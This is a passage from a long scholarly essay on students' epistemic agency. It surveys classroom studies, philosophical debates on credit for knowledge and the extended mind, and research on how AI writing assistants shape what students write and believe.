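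The two authors also hold that a community's knowledge exists outside its members' heads. The state of knowledge in chemistry, for example, lies in the theories and discussions that chemists share, not in what the average chemist or the best one knows. Students can add to this kind of shared knowledge too. Scardamalia's group built software for this purpose, called Knowledge Forum, in which students post notes to a common database and then cite, question and revise one another's. One fifth grader, commenting on a classmate's work on heredity, said that "Mendel worked on Karen's problem".

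### Agency that belongs to a group

Damşa and colleagues (2010) studied two groups of university students who were designing training materials for clients. The researchers defined *shared epistemic agency* as the capacity that enables groups to make deliberate joint efforts "to create shared knowledge objects", such as a report or a design. Nieminen and Ketonen (2023), in *Epistemic agency: a link between assessment, knowledge and society*, summarise its two dimensions. The knowledge-related dimension includes producing and sharing ideas, and the regulative dimension includes setting goals and monitoring them.

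The regulative dimension covers much of what Scardamalia wanted teachers to hand over to students. The new idea is that a group can have epistemic agency even if no member does all of the work. One student may supply most of the ideas while another notices what is missing.

This makes it risky to infer anything about one member from what the group achieves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dan had written their essay on cars together, with Ana supplying the argument, Ben checking the sources and Dan doing nothing. The group would have generated and validated its claims, but Dan would have had no more to do with them than before.

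*Epistemic agency for costructuring expansive knowledge-building practices*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes shared agency over a longer period in a Grade 5 class. The researchers followed 22 students for seven months as they investigated the systems of the human body. They used interactional ethnography, which closely traces how people establish what they are doing together through their interactions. They followed one group studying the eye in particular detail.

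Zhang and colleagues looked for "agentic moves", actions by which students shaped the direction or organisation of the inquiry. With their teacher's support, the students built up a changing set of questions and formed flexible groups to pursue them. The researchers call this process *reflective structuration*, in which students create a structure for their work, such as a list of topics, let it guide them for a time and revise it as they learn more. This is close to what Scardamalia had asked for, because students were changing the plan as well as carrying it out. It is hard to tell how much the teacher's support contributed. The study covered a single class of ten-year-olds, so it can show that children of that age are able to work this way, but not how often they would.

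Other classrooms offer some support. *Designs for Collective Cognitive Responsibility in Knowledge-Building Communities* (Zhang, Scardamalia and colleagues, 2009) compared three ways of organising a class, each used for one year. In the third year, students formed and disbanded small teams as they wished, and this arrangement produced the highest level of collective responsibility and the greatest advance in knowledge. Because it came last, growing experience with the approach may explain part of the result. *Reflective Structuration of Knowledge Building Practices in Grade 5 Science Classrooms* followed two further classes under another teacher, and there too the process helped sustain and deepen the inquiry with little advance scripting.

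In *Intellectual Stewardship*, Zhang (2026) restates the concept for generative AI, defining epistemic agency as students' "personal and collective capacity" to shape the work of building knowledge, including its goals, processes, tools and roles. Under this definition, students should also help decide whether to use an AI system, and for which part of the work.

### Deciding what counts as knowledge

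*Examining Classroom Science Practice Communities* (Stroupe, 2014) defines epistemic agents as individuals or groups who "take, or are granted, responsibility" for shaping a community's knowledge and practice. Because responsibility can be granted, a student's agency depends partly on how other people treat them.

Stroupe followed five science teachers in the north-western United States through their first year in the job. All five had taken his course on *ambitious instruction*, in which a class works on students' own ideas over time. He chose Maria, Joseph and Karen because they had readily tried this during their training, and Rebecca and Lucy because they had mostly taught in what he calls a conservative way, supplying correct information for students to reproduce. He filmed each teacher in October, through a whole unit between January and April, and again in May or June, and interviewed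 each one twice.

He coded this material for *cognitive authority*, the power of certain people to have their understanding count as expert knowledge. He also coded it for "who knows", meaning whether a class treated science as private work by individuals or public work by everyone.

Teachers in the two groups often used the same words for different purposes. Karen would ask "What do you mean?" and invite the student to say more, while Lucy followed the same question with "Do you really mean something else?" When a student, Fernando, suggested that the earth is closer to the sun in summer, Maria didn't correct him. She and the class put his hypothesis on a poster and returned to it after each activity, until Fernando himself said that the data did not support it. Lucy ended one lesson by lining her students up at the door, where each had to state a correct fact about valence electrons before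 leaving.

In the three ambitious classrooms, at least half of the students usually shared a science idea in each lesson. In Lucy's classroom, more than half did so in only one lesson, and on Stroupe's last visit to Rebecca's classroom, nobody did. Maria's students shared more than 60 ideas in one lesson.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Stroupe picked the teachers for how they already taught, so it is not very surprising that students talked more when their teachers wanted them to. He also did all the coding himself and acknowledges that he advocates ambitious teaching. A more interesting finding, which he did not expect, is that students of Maria, Joseph and Karen began to press one another for evidence, propose experiments and judge how well a classmate had supported an idea, as their teachers did. Stroupe never saw Rebecca's or Lucy's students do this. His evidence is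 about how students took part, so it doesn't show whether they understood more science.

In *Addressing the epistemic elephant in the room*, Miller, Manz, Stroupe and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to the Next Generation Science Standards, a widely used set of goals for American schools. The standards expect students to do science instead of memorising it. Miller and colleagues see a contradiction in this, because other people have already chosen the practices students will carry out and the content they will learn. Their example is a seventh-grade class that has to work out which of two lakes is more at risk of invasion by the spiny water flea. The researchers argue that the contradiction remains even in this lesson, which most reformers would approve of.

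They cite Stroupe for their definition of epistemic agency but replace responsibility with power, making it "the power to shape the knowledge production and practices of a community". The change is important because a teacher can make students responsible for a group's conclusion while giving them a worksheet that allows only one conclusion, which leaves them very little power.

By this standard, none of the four students who wrote about cars had much agency. The teacher set the question and was the only person who read the essays, so they could not change what the class accepted as knowledge. This is as true of Ana, who worked out her own argument, as it is of Dan, and it would have been true without AI.

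### Power among students

*A Call to Explicitly Name and Account for Power in Epistemic Agency Research* (2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on moving agency from the teacher to the class and know little about how students then negotiate it among themselves. It argues that power relations within schools affect who gets to contribute, and proposes studying *epistemic exclusion*, in which a group shuts out someone's knowledge or ways of knowing.

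*Okay We're Doing My Idea* (Baze, González-Howard and colleagues, 2025) describes a group working on engineering design challenges in an eighth-grade science class in Texas. In the autumn, a girl called Kai and three classmates designed a container to keep vaccines cold for 24 hours without refrigeration. Kai presented two designs, the others asked questions, and the group made decisions together. By February, a boy called Jeremy had replaced one of the girls, and the task was to design a crash barrier. According to the others, Jeremy pushed his own design through without discussion. Kai suggested improving it before they built it, but he insisted on testing it first, which the teacher had also told the group to do.

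Baze and colleagues conclude that authority in the group had become polarised, and that gender may have played a substantial part. They did not interview Jeremy, and the task had changed along with the membership. The teacher had skipped a stage in which groups usually revise their designs after criticism from other students. The effect of gender is therefore hard to separate from that of Jeremy's manner or the teacher's instructions. Whatever the cause, Kai lost much of her say in a few months, and there is no reason to think she had become worse at engineering.

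In *Why aren't you listening to me?!*, Schellinger, Gomez and colleagues report a starker case. Jessie, a Black girl in middle school, had to decide with her group whether an unknown organism was a plant or an animal. She argued for a plant and kept asking for evidence that it was an animal. Lee argued for an animal, offered little evidence and mocked the others. The student writing the group's poster put down Lee's answer, though he told the teacher that everyone else disagreed with it. The teacher told him to "just roll with that", and Jessie then had to present the poster. In a later lesson with a different group, she wrote her ideas on a piece of paper and passed it to a classmate, who glanced at it and put it down.

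Schellinger and colleagues quote González-Howard and McNeill, who hold that true epistemic agency exists only when authority is "realized equally amongst all classroom members". Taken literally, this implies that Lee had no agency either, although he got his claim onto the poster against the majority's wishes. Equality is a good aim for a class, but making it a condition for anyone to have agency hides the difference between Lee and Jessie that research on power should reveal.

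Stroupe can partly answer the charge of neglecting power. In 2014 he described power as "undertheorized" in science education, and he studied cognitive authority for that reason. *Naming and disrupting epistemic injustice* (2024) distinguishes four levels at which schools and museums can wrong people as knowers, from moment-to-moment interactions up to relations with national institutions. The critics' narrower point still holds, because Stroupe's figures record only how many students shared ideas. Jessie shared many, but such figures would not show whether her classmates took any notice.

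### Capability and feeling

University students mostly show what they know through assessment, and Nieminen and Ketonen build their definition around it. They define epistemic agency as students' capability to "agentically evaluate, produce, use and transform knowledge". The word "agentically" could make this definition circular, but their criticism of assessment partly clarifies what they mean. Students usually write essays and reports for a mark from a teacher who already knows the subject. Nieminen and Ketonen would like more of this work to be useful to somebody else.

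Educational researchers borrow a demanding description from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who says that epistemic agents should act as people who "make the rules, devise the methods, and set the standards that bind them". Read strictly, this would exclude many working scientists, who use methods they inherited. It more plausibly describes what a community does together, with students gradually joining in.

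Nieminen and Ketonen also take an "ecological" view of epistemic agency, in which it arises from relations between people, tools and surroundings and is not something individuals possess. This seems to conflict with calling it a capability, since capabilities normally belong to someone. Simion's distinction between capacity and ability might help reconcile the two. A student who can evaluate evidence keeps that capacity during a multiple-choice test but has no chance to use it.

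In another paper, written with Haataja and Cobb, Nieminen defines students' epistemic agency as "their sense of agency in using, evaluating and producing knowledge". Carrigan quotes this definition in a blog post on what separates students' active uses of AI from passive ones, and describes the study behind it. The researchers asked students to explain how they had learned on a course with authentic assessment, meaning tasks that resemble work outside the university. They identified themes in these accounts, such as a sense of being an active learner and a sense of contributing to society.

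Carrigan thinks universities could ask students about their use of AI in the same way. He wants to take the answers seriously but not literally, because students cannot determine on their own whether a feeling of ownership matches real agency. This caution is sensible, and it counts against defining epistemic agency as a sense of agency. Under that definition, a student who feels active while copying out an AI system's reasoning could not be mistaken about having agency.

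### One student, four answers

Researchers define agency as different kinds of things. Some definitions combine several kinds, so the last column gives only the main emphasis.

| Source | Key words | What agency mainly is |
|---|---|---|
| Scardamalia | Taking over "executive processes" | An action |
| Damşa and colleagues | Enabling groups "to create shared knowledge objects" | A capacity of a group |
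| Stroupe | "take, or are granted, responsibility" | A position, taken or granted |
| Miller and colleagues | "the power to shape" knowledge and practices | A position |
| Nieminen and Ketonen | Capability to "evaluate, produce, use and transform" | A capacity that depends on surroundings |
| Nieminen, Haataja and Cobb | "sense of agency" | A feeling |
| Zhang | "personal and collective capacity" | A capacity of persons and groups |

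The different kinds of definition lead to different conclusions about Kai. Her capacity was presumably the same in February as in the autumn. Her actions were similar too, since she kept proposing designs and giving reasons for them. But she lost her position, because the group no longer treated her proposals as something it had to consider.

When Baze and colleagues interviewed the original group in May, one classmate described Kai as the leader on the vaccine project and another said that she had been good at the science. Kai answered that she "just did what needed to be done in the packet", meaning the worksheets. She apparently had little sense of agency even when her position was strongest. She may only have been modest, which is a problem for researchers who measure agency by asking students about it.

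The opposite mismatch is also possible. Chloe may feel that she has worked out a view about cars when she has only agreed with one. A quiet student in Joseph's class is always invited to shape the discussion, and may know enough to do so, but he takes no action until he speaks or writes something.

These definitions are compatible. A student can act only if she has some capacity and other people give her some room, and acting may change how she sees herself. Researchers run into problems when they treat one of these as evidence of another, for instance by inferring from a questionnaire that students did the thinking. What the student did matters most in determining who generated a claim and who tested it. Her position and feelings help explain why she did or didn't act.

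### Single beliefs and shared work

Philosophers do not have one definition either. Till Vierkant, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Tinkering Mind* that they use "epistemic agency" with two incompatible meanings. One is intentional mental action, such as Olson's whisky drinker training his palate. The other is a non-voluntary kind of evaluation, which is closer to Hieronymi's view of believing. Both concern what happens in one person's mind, and the usual test case is a single belief.

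Jessie's case shows what this focus reveals and what it misses. A philosopher would want to know whether she had good reason to think that the organism was a plant. Schellinger and colleagues quote her as saying that the cell had no wall, which would normally be evidence against its being a plant. She may have been wrong, but their main finding doesn't depend on whether she was, because a group that ignores a member's reasons treats her badly even if she is mistaken. But a teacher needs to know both whether the group considered her reasons and whether those reasons were good, since a class can listen to everyone and still end up believing something false.

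Jessie ended the lesson by presenting, on her group's behalf, a claim that she and most of the group rejected. Her agency still looks intact if we consider only her belief, because she held a view, defended it and asked for evidence that would change her mind. She also passes the test of Exercise Minimalism, since Lee did nothing to obstruct her capacity to respond to reasons. The problem lies in how the group decided what to claim.

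*Defining Epistemic Agency* (Meek, 2026), a doctoral thesis, brought the two traditions together. Meek held focus groups with epistemologists, with educational psychologists and with both at once, and interviewed participants about how their ideas developed during the study. The analysis supported the educational researchers on one central point, that epistemic agency is social and depends on its surroundings. Focus groups can show what experts find persuasive in conversation, but not whether the experts are right.

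Meek also concludes, in a view closer to Simion's, that a good account should cover the "messy" forms that agency takes in classrooms, including undesirable ones. It should be both descriptive and normative, explaining when someone exercises agency and when they exercise it well. Educational researchers tend not to separate the two, because they usually present agency as something that schools should promote. Jeremy did more than anyone to shape what his group made and how it worked, so he is an epistemic agent by Stroupe's definition, but no teacher would call him a success. Exercise Minimalism easily accommodates such cases, since it allows that people can exercise agency badly.

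Meek also concludes that epistemic agency is better understood as a complex system than as a construct. In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as test anxiety, that researchers try to measure. In a system, a student's knowledge, her classmates, the task and the teacher all affect one another, which would explain why replacing one member could change so much for Kai.

A definition of agency that includes the student's tools describes classrooms convincingly, but it is hard to use in research on whether AI reduces students' agency, which has to treat AI as a possible cause and agency as the effect. It is simpler to use the word only for the student's own part in the work, and to count classmates, teachers and AI systems among the things that help or hinder it.

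## When an idea counts as the student's own

If "agency" covers only the student's own part in the work, we have to identify that part. No student does all the work behind an idea. Ana's argument about cars drew on a geography lesson, and her teacher had supplied the question. So whether a student generated an idea depends on which parts of the work she did and how much those parts matter.

### The parts of an idea

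An essay or a solution involves at least six kinds of work, and Ana and Ben did different amounts of it.

| Part | In the essay about cars | Ana's essay | Ben's essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Should the town ban cars from its centre? | Teacher | Teacher |
| Framing the problem | Treating it as a matter of clean air and trade | Ana | AI |
| Making the claim | The town should ban them | Ana | AI |
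| Finding evidence | What happens to shops after a ban | Ana, from memory | AI, with Ben checking |
| Drawing inferences | Why steady trade counts in favour of a ban | Ana | AI |
| Wording | The sentences themselves | Ana, then AI | AI, unless Ben rewrote it |

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) uses an older model of writing by Flower and Hayes that divides the work differently, into four processes within one writer. A *proposer* comes up with ideas, a *translator* puts them into language, a *transcriber* gets the words onto the page and an *evaluator* judges the result. Every row of the table except the last is the proposer's work.

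Making the claim is one of the smallest parts of the work here, because the teacher's question has two possible answers and a student could pick one by tossing a coin. Most of the thinking goes into the framing and the inferences. Ana framed the question as one about air and trade. If she had framed it around disabled residents who need to park near the shops, she would have written a different essay. She also had to work out that trade mattered because an opponent of the ban would predict ruin for the shops.

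A math word problem about two trains is usually hard because the student has to turn it into an equation. If she does that herself and has software solve the equation, she has done most of the thinking, unless the lesson was about solving equations. So the purpose of a task affects which parts a student can safely hand over.

Finding evidence may take a lot of thought or hardly any. Looking up a figure is clerical work once you know which figure you need. It is harder to realise that the takings of shops in other towns would help settle the dispute, and that step belongs with the framing.

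Scardamalia, who wants students to take over the teacher's planning, would probably put more weight on choosing the question. That makes sense for dissertations, where a good question can be half the achievement. But teachers set most of the questions in school, so if students had to choose the question for the answer to count as their own, very little schoolwork would ever have contained a student's own idea.

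Wording usually matters least, though it can't always be separated from the idea. In a study by Bhat and colleagues, an AI assistant offered one participant a sentence saying that "overall" social media is good for society. The participant wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms and deleted "overall", which changed the claim. Some people also find out what they think only by writing it down, so they lose more than most when AI writes their sentences.

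A rough test is whether the argument would have been different if the student had thought differently. Ana's essay would have made other points if she had grown up on a farm or remembered another lesson. A classmate who typed the teacher's question into the same chatbot as Ben would have received much the same essay. The test also allows for degrees, so a student who gives a chatbot two reasons of her own and asks it for a third has generated most of the argument. Effort that doesn't change the argument, such as twenty minutes spent on instructions about tone and length, doesn't count toward generating it.

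### Credit for being right

Philosophers have a more developed account of when a success belongs to a person, though they built it to explain knowledge, not originality. On the *credit view*, a person who knows something deserves credit for getting it right. Sosa, who ties agency to competence, says that a belief is knowledge when it is *apt*, meaning correct because of a competence the person exercised in suitable conditions. John Greco says that someone knows something when her reliable abilities are the most salient part of the explanation of why she has a true belief.

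Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, uses basketball to illustrate the credit view of knowledge before arguing against it. A professional's long shot goes in because of skill, while Lackey's would go in by luck. The credit view likewise separates knowing from guessing correctly, and it explains why knowing is better, since people value a success more when it comes from ability.

The credit view seems to explain why a student might not know what her AI-assisted essay says, but it raises the same doubt about what students learn from textbooks. If Chloe's essay is right about the shops, that is mostly because of the sources behind the AI's answer and hardly at all because of Chloe, so the view would imply that she doesn't know what her essay says about them. A student who learns the date of a battle from a textbook is in much the same position.

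Lackey's objection uses an everyday case of this kind. Morris has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult he sees, who happens to know the city very well and tells him it is two blocks east. Morris believes her at once. Lackey thinks Morris now obviously knows where the tower is. But the passerby's familiarity with Chicago explains why his belief is true far more than his own abilities do.

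Wayne Riggs replies that Morris doesn't know, because picking a stranger at random and believing whatever she says is "terrible epistemic practice". Lackey answers that Morris is less passive than that. He would not have believed someone who was obviously drunk, or who told him that the tower was in France, and he knows something about how people behave when asked for directions. Lackey counts this as enough for knowledge, but it doesn't explain how he came to be right that the tower was two blocks east.

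Greco defends the view differently, arguing that anyone who learns from testimony must be good at telling reliable speakers from unreliable ones, and that this ability earns the credit. Lackey objects that if Morris only has to avoid toddlers and drunks, his ability explains too little to earn him credit. If he has to tell a knowledgeable local from a plausible liar, hardly anyone could do it, and people would know much less than they think. For example, a passenger on a plane can't tell whether the woman in the next seat is really a nurse called Amanda, and a student in her first physics course can't judge whether her teacher is reliable.

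Greco, Riggs and Sosa also say that credit can be shared. Sosa compares the listener to a quarterback, who deserves partial credit for a touchdown pass even though somebody else caught it. Lackey agrees that people can share credit, as two birdwatchers do when they pool what they know to identify an eagle. But she objects that if Morris's small contribution earns a share, credit becomes too easy to earn. Eyesight did far more to give the driver among the fake barns a true belief than Morris's abilities did to give him one. If he deserves credit, so does the driver, and then credit no longer separates knowledge from luck.

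Sosa accepts this result for the barns and grants the driver animal knowledge. He resists it in other cases of luck by pointing out that a competence can explain why someone *has* a belief without explaining why the belief is *correct*. Lackey replies with Isabella, a student who spends three days on a long proof. Her roommate secretly removes a negation sign one night and adds one elsewhere the next. The two changes cancel out, and Isabella reaches a true conclusion. She worked through many of the steps correctly, so her competence partly explains her success, yet she was too lucky to count as knowing.

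This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define knowledge as creditable true belief, but teachers need less than a definition. Lackey allows that a patient who carefully researches a doctor's record before accepting a diagnosis may deserve some credit for believing the truth. This kind of credit comes in degrees and grows with the work a person puts into choosing and testing a source.

But generating an idea is different from deserving credit for being right. Fernando, the pupil who suggested that the earth is closer to the sun in summer, produced his own hypothesis and was wrong. A student who copies a correct answer is right but did nothing to produce the answer. Sosa's distinction is useful here, even if it doesn't rescue his theory. Ana's thinking explains why her argument exists, but not why her claim about the shops is correct, if it is.

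### Whether a chatbot can be part of a student's mind

Michael Wheeler observes that philosophers who hold the credit view usually assume the abilities that earn credit are inside the head. Without that assumption, a student might deserve credit for what she does with AI just as she does for what she remembers.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, give the best-known argument that thinking can happen partly outside the head. They start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape ninety degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that everyone would call the turning thinking if a brain implant did it, and they see no good reason to treat the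 button differently just because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook where he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

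Clark and Chalmers don't think every handy source of information is part of someone's mind. They list four features that make Otto's case convincing, and a student's chatbot has them to varying degrees.

**Constant use.** When his notebook might be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it. A few students may rely on a chatbot this heavily, but a student who often answers questions without it does not.

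**Easy access.** A chatbot on a phone is about as easy to reach as a notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow occasional interruptions, since Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. A supervised exam is a more serious interruption, because it removes the chatbot just when the student needs it.

**Automatic endorsement.** Otto accepts what he reads in the notebook without questioning it. Chloe comes fairly close to doing the same, but Ben doesn't, because he checked the sources.

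**Past endorsement.** The address is in Otto's notebook because he once accepted it and wrote it down, but a chatbot's argument is usually new to the student.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary. If it isn't, a heavy and trusting user would already believe almost anything the chatbot was going to tell her. Chloe would have believed the argument for the ban before she asked for it. Carter and Kallestrup, in *Varieties of Cognitive Integration*, report a similar worry among epistemologists, that extending the mind would give people an "untoward explosion of knowledge".

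Automatic endorsement raises a different difficulty. A student who questions a chatbot's answers is using it well, but this makes it less like Otto's notebook. The chatbot comes closest to being part of her mind when she stops checking it. Clark and Chalmers wrote in 1998 that the internet would probably fail several of their criteria for being part of a user's mind unless the user was unusually reliant and trusting, and few teachers would want their students to become that reliant and trusting.

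A notebook stores what someone has accepted, whereas a chatbot composes something new, so the argument about Tetris may fit a chatbot better than the one about Otto. The Tetris argument requires a two-way interaction in which both sides help to drive the result. A student who sketches an argument, asks for objections, revises it and asks again could meet this requirement. Dan could not plausibly have met it by typing in one question. Clark and Chalmers would go further and treat a person and a well-integrated tool as a single extended self. But if every student in the class has the same chatbot, the teacher will still want to know what each of them added.

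*ChatGPT and the Technology‑Education Tension* (Cassinadri, 2024) explains and criticises Duncan Pritchard's application of the extended mind to education. Pritchard thinks that education should mainly develop students' *cognitive character*, which consists of natural faculties (such as memory), acquired abilities (such as arithmetic) and intellectual virtues (such as open-mindedness). Schools therefore face a conflict, because students need practice with the tools people use outside school, but relying on those tools may weaken the abilities schools are trying to build.

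Pritchard's solution is that a tool can become part of a student's cognitive character, but only if it contributes to her thinking and is closely integrated with it. A chatbot easily contributes, but its integration is more doubtful, because people have some sense of when their own memory is shaky, while a chatbot's wrong answers can read just as well as its right ones. Cassinadri says one aim of education is for students to know which tools are available, how reliable they are and why. A student who knew this about a chatbot would be better able to integrate it, though she would also accept its answers less automatically than Otto accepts his notes.

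Cassinadri doubts that Pritchard's proposal solves the problem. Supporters of the extended mind disagree about when a tool becomes part of the mind. On a rival view, embedded cognition, tools affect thinking but are never part of it, and no experiment seems able to distinguish the two views. Pritchard concedes that genuine extension may be rare, in which case his solution would cover few of the ways students use technology.

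*Agentivism*, a theory of learning for the age of AI, proposes that AI-assisted work becomes a student's own capability through "reconstructive internalization", in which she reworks the output into something she can use without the same support. The evidence is that she can later explain the idea, adapt it or apply it with less help. This account avoids the question of where the mind ends. It sensibly explains how a student comes to have an idea that began elsewhere, but she still didn't generate it, just as a student who understands one of Euclid's proofs didn't discover it.

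### Sharing the work with AI

Several recent proposals start from the student and the AI together instead of the student alone. *Learning with machines* (2026) introduces *epistemic co-agency* because older theories of learning assume that only humans do the work of knowing. It describes co-agency as a stance in which learners argue with an AI's output, challenge its assumptions and bring out its contradictions. In *Strengthening Human Epistemic Agency in the Symbiotic Learning Partnership*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe people and generative AI as having "shared epistemic agency", a phrase that other researchers apply to groups of students. They argue that learners who can adapt their views about knowledge get more out of AI, and that using AI may also change those views.

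The learner does nearly everything in these descriptions of "co-agency", even though the word suggests two agents. A student who challenges an assumption exercises agency whether the assumption came from a chatbot or a newspaper. Students can therefore take the recommended stance without accepting that the chatbot is an agent.

Poudyal gives the AI a larger role. His framework has a relational dimension (how students and AI divide the tasks), a regulatory one (planning and reflection), and a pedagogical one. He asks for a clear account of who decided which tasks went to the AI and which to the student. Students may use AI to help formulate their objectives, for instance, but they must stay in control of those objectives.

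A natural objection is that a system can't share agency over a claim it isn't answerable for. A chatbot will give reasons when asked and withdraw a claim under pressure, but nobody can hold it accountable for its claims.

Poudyal replies that sharing agency "does not imply equality". This works if sharing agency just means that the human and the AI both contribute to generating a claim. But he also describes them as jointly responsible for an educational outcome, which is harder to defend because he holds only the human accountable for it. Calling the AI a contributor and the student the agent would express the defensible part of his view more clearly.

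Another approach treats AI as part of the surroundings in which people come to know things. *Beyond Tools* (Chen, 2025) calls these surroundings *epistemic infrastructure*. Weather forecasting, with its instruments, models and institutions, is one example. People who rely on it delegate part of their knowing and are usually right to, because everyone involved wants accurate forecasts. Social media is worse infrastructure for knowing, because its designers aim to hold attention rather than produce well-founded beliefs.

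Chen takes over three conditions that Lavinia Marin developed for social media, and says that an infrastructure has to meet them to support epistemic agency:

- **Skilled epistemic actions.** People must be able to use their knowledge and judgement, for example by questioning or refining an answer. A system that only lets them accept or reject it falls short.
- **Epistemic sensitivity.** People must be able to notice when a situation calls for such skill. Answers that look authoritative can dull this.
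- **Habit-building.** Repeated use must leave people with good habits. Chen suggests "speed bumps", such as making users verify an answer before acting on it.

A chatbot can meet the first condition well, because a student can ask it almost anything. The other two depend more on what its design encourages. Chen reaches a similar conclusion about MagicSchool, a service that generates lesson plans for teachers. Teachers can rework the plans as much as they like, but the service is marketed as a way to save time and does little to reward reworking them. Chen studied only the tool, so the analysis shows what its design encourages but not how teachers respond.

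### When the idea comes from the assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favoring one side. Participants then answered a survey about their own attitudes, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they said they believed. Most participants did not notice that it was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

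Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same in two further experiments, both preregistered, with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did.

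A change of attitude doesn't by itself show that the AI generated anyone's ideas, since a leaflet can change minds too. To study the writing process more closely, Bhat and colleagues had 19 new participants write with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

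The assistant made suggestions after writers paused for about two seconds, often when they were looking for their next idea. "I'm not in my head thinking," one participant said. "I'm reading." Writers then tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion. If they did, they often kept it and added something from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this *reactive writing*. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant.

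These writers could honestly endorse each sentence they accepted, but they hadn't chosen the set of considerations they were selecting from. In the terms of the table above, the assistant had taken over much of the framing, while the writers often still supplied their own examples. In *Generative midtended cognition*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for such cases, in which a work is neither wholly directed by its creator nor simply the result of an outside process.

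In Bhat and colleagues' study, people with an assistant took on average about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session, and the researchers estimate that people spent at least 37 seconds evaluating them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the positive one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider world. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

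Writers who saw suggestions on a topic were also more likely to cover it, even after Bhat and colleagues allowed for text the writers had accepted directly. But the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so a writer already discussing loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness. The difference between the groups is better evidence because the researchers decided who got which assistant.

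Suggestions sometimes influenced even the writers who rejected them. One participant disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wrote against the points it raised, so the assistant helped determine what the essay was about. Another, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop the suggestions from appearing.

Most participants still felt in control because they could always delete or change the text. But they had mostly agreed with sentences without testing them, which put them in Chloe's position rather than Ben's. One participant read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and then began accepting sentences without reading to the end, which is close to how Otto treats his notebook.

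It is hard to say how large the effect would be in coursework. The researchers made the assistants biased on purpose, and the participants wrote short, ungraded posts, typically about 112 words long. An inline assistant also makes suggestions without being asked, whereas a chatbot normally responds only when prompted, but a chatbot can supply a complete argument instead of half a sentence. The experiments show that AI can take over part of the work of generating ideas while the writer still feels in charge. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said, "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

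### Ana and Ben

Ana generated her argument because she framed the problem, chose the reasons and worked out how they supported the conclusion. A student who thought differently would have written something else. She still generated it even though the teacher set the question and her facts came from a lesson. The AI's polishing matters only if it changed her claim, for example by turning "shops would probably not lose trade" into "shops would not lose trade".

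The order of her work also matters. She had her argument before she opened the chatbot, so it could not have influenced which reasons she chose. If she had drafted the essay with an inline assistant switched on, she might sincerely give the same account of her work and be wrong about where some of it came from.

The AI framed the problem, made the claim and connected the evidence to it, so Ben did not generate his argument, even though he checked the sources afterwards. If he had found a weak source, dropped the point it supported and thought of a better one, that part of the essay would have been his.

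Ben has a better claim than Ana to know what happens to shops after a ban. If both are right, Ben is right partly because he read the sources, much like Lackey's patient who looked into the doctor's record. Ana is right because a half-remembered fact happened to be accurate, or because whoever told her was reliable. If the teacher set the essay to give the class practice in constructing an argument, Ben missed that practice, but if she wanted them to find out whether a ban would harm the shops, he did it better than Ana.

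## Checking AI's answers and deferring to them

Ben checked the sources behind his AI-written argument, and Chloe believed hers without checking. Chloe's choice might still have been sensible if the AI system is usually right about such things and she usually isn't. Checking takes time, and a student who checks badly may reject correct answers. Whether Chloe was right to believe the AI straight away depends partly on what kind of source she was relying on.

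### What kind of source AI is

Philosophers have separate accounts of how people learn from instruments and how they learn from other people. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that neither account fits learning from a chatbot.

A driver who reads a fuel gauge relies on a causal chain from the fuel to the needle. Philosophers who write about instruments ask whether that chain is reliable and whether the driver can read the dial. Sosa adds that people need some reason to trust an instrument, which they usually get by repeatedly finding it right. A student who has spent a term comparing a chatbot's answers with her textbook has this kind of evidence. But a gauge measures only one thing, so its past record is a good guide to its next reading, whereas a chatbot that has been right about photosynthesis may still be wrong about shops. Freiman objects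 that these accounts of instruments assess the device and the user's senses but not the content of a statement in ordinary language.

Accounts of testimony deal with statements, but most philosophers hold that only people can testify. Freiman traces this view to the assumptions that testifiers intend to tell someone something, are responsible for its truth, and are the sort of thing one can trust. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly classes automated train announcements as fake testimony. Green, however, sees no need for a separate category, because beliefs that come from machines can have the same content as beliefs that come from speakers and draw on the same abilities in the hearer. Freiman replies that this would mean crediting machines with intentions and responsibilities. Green might instead deny that testimony requires them.

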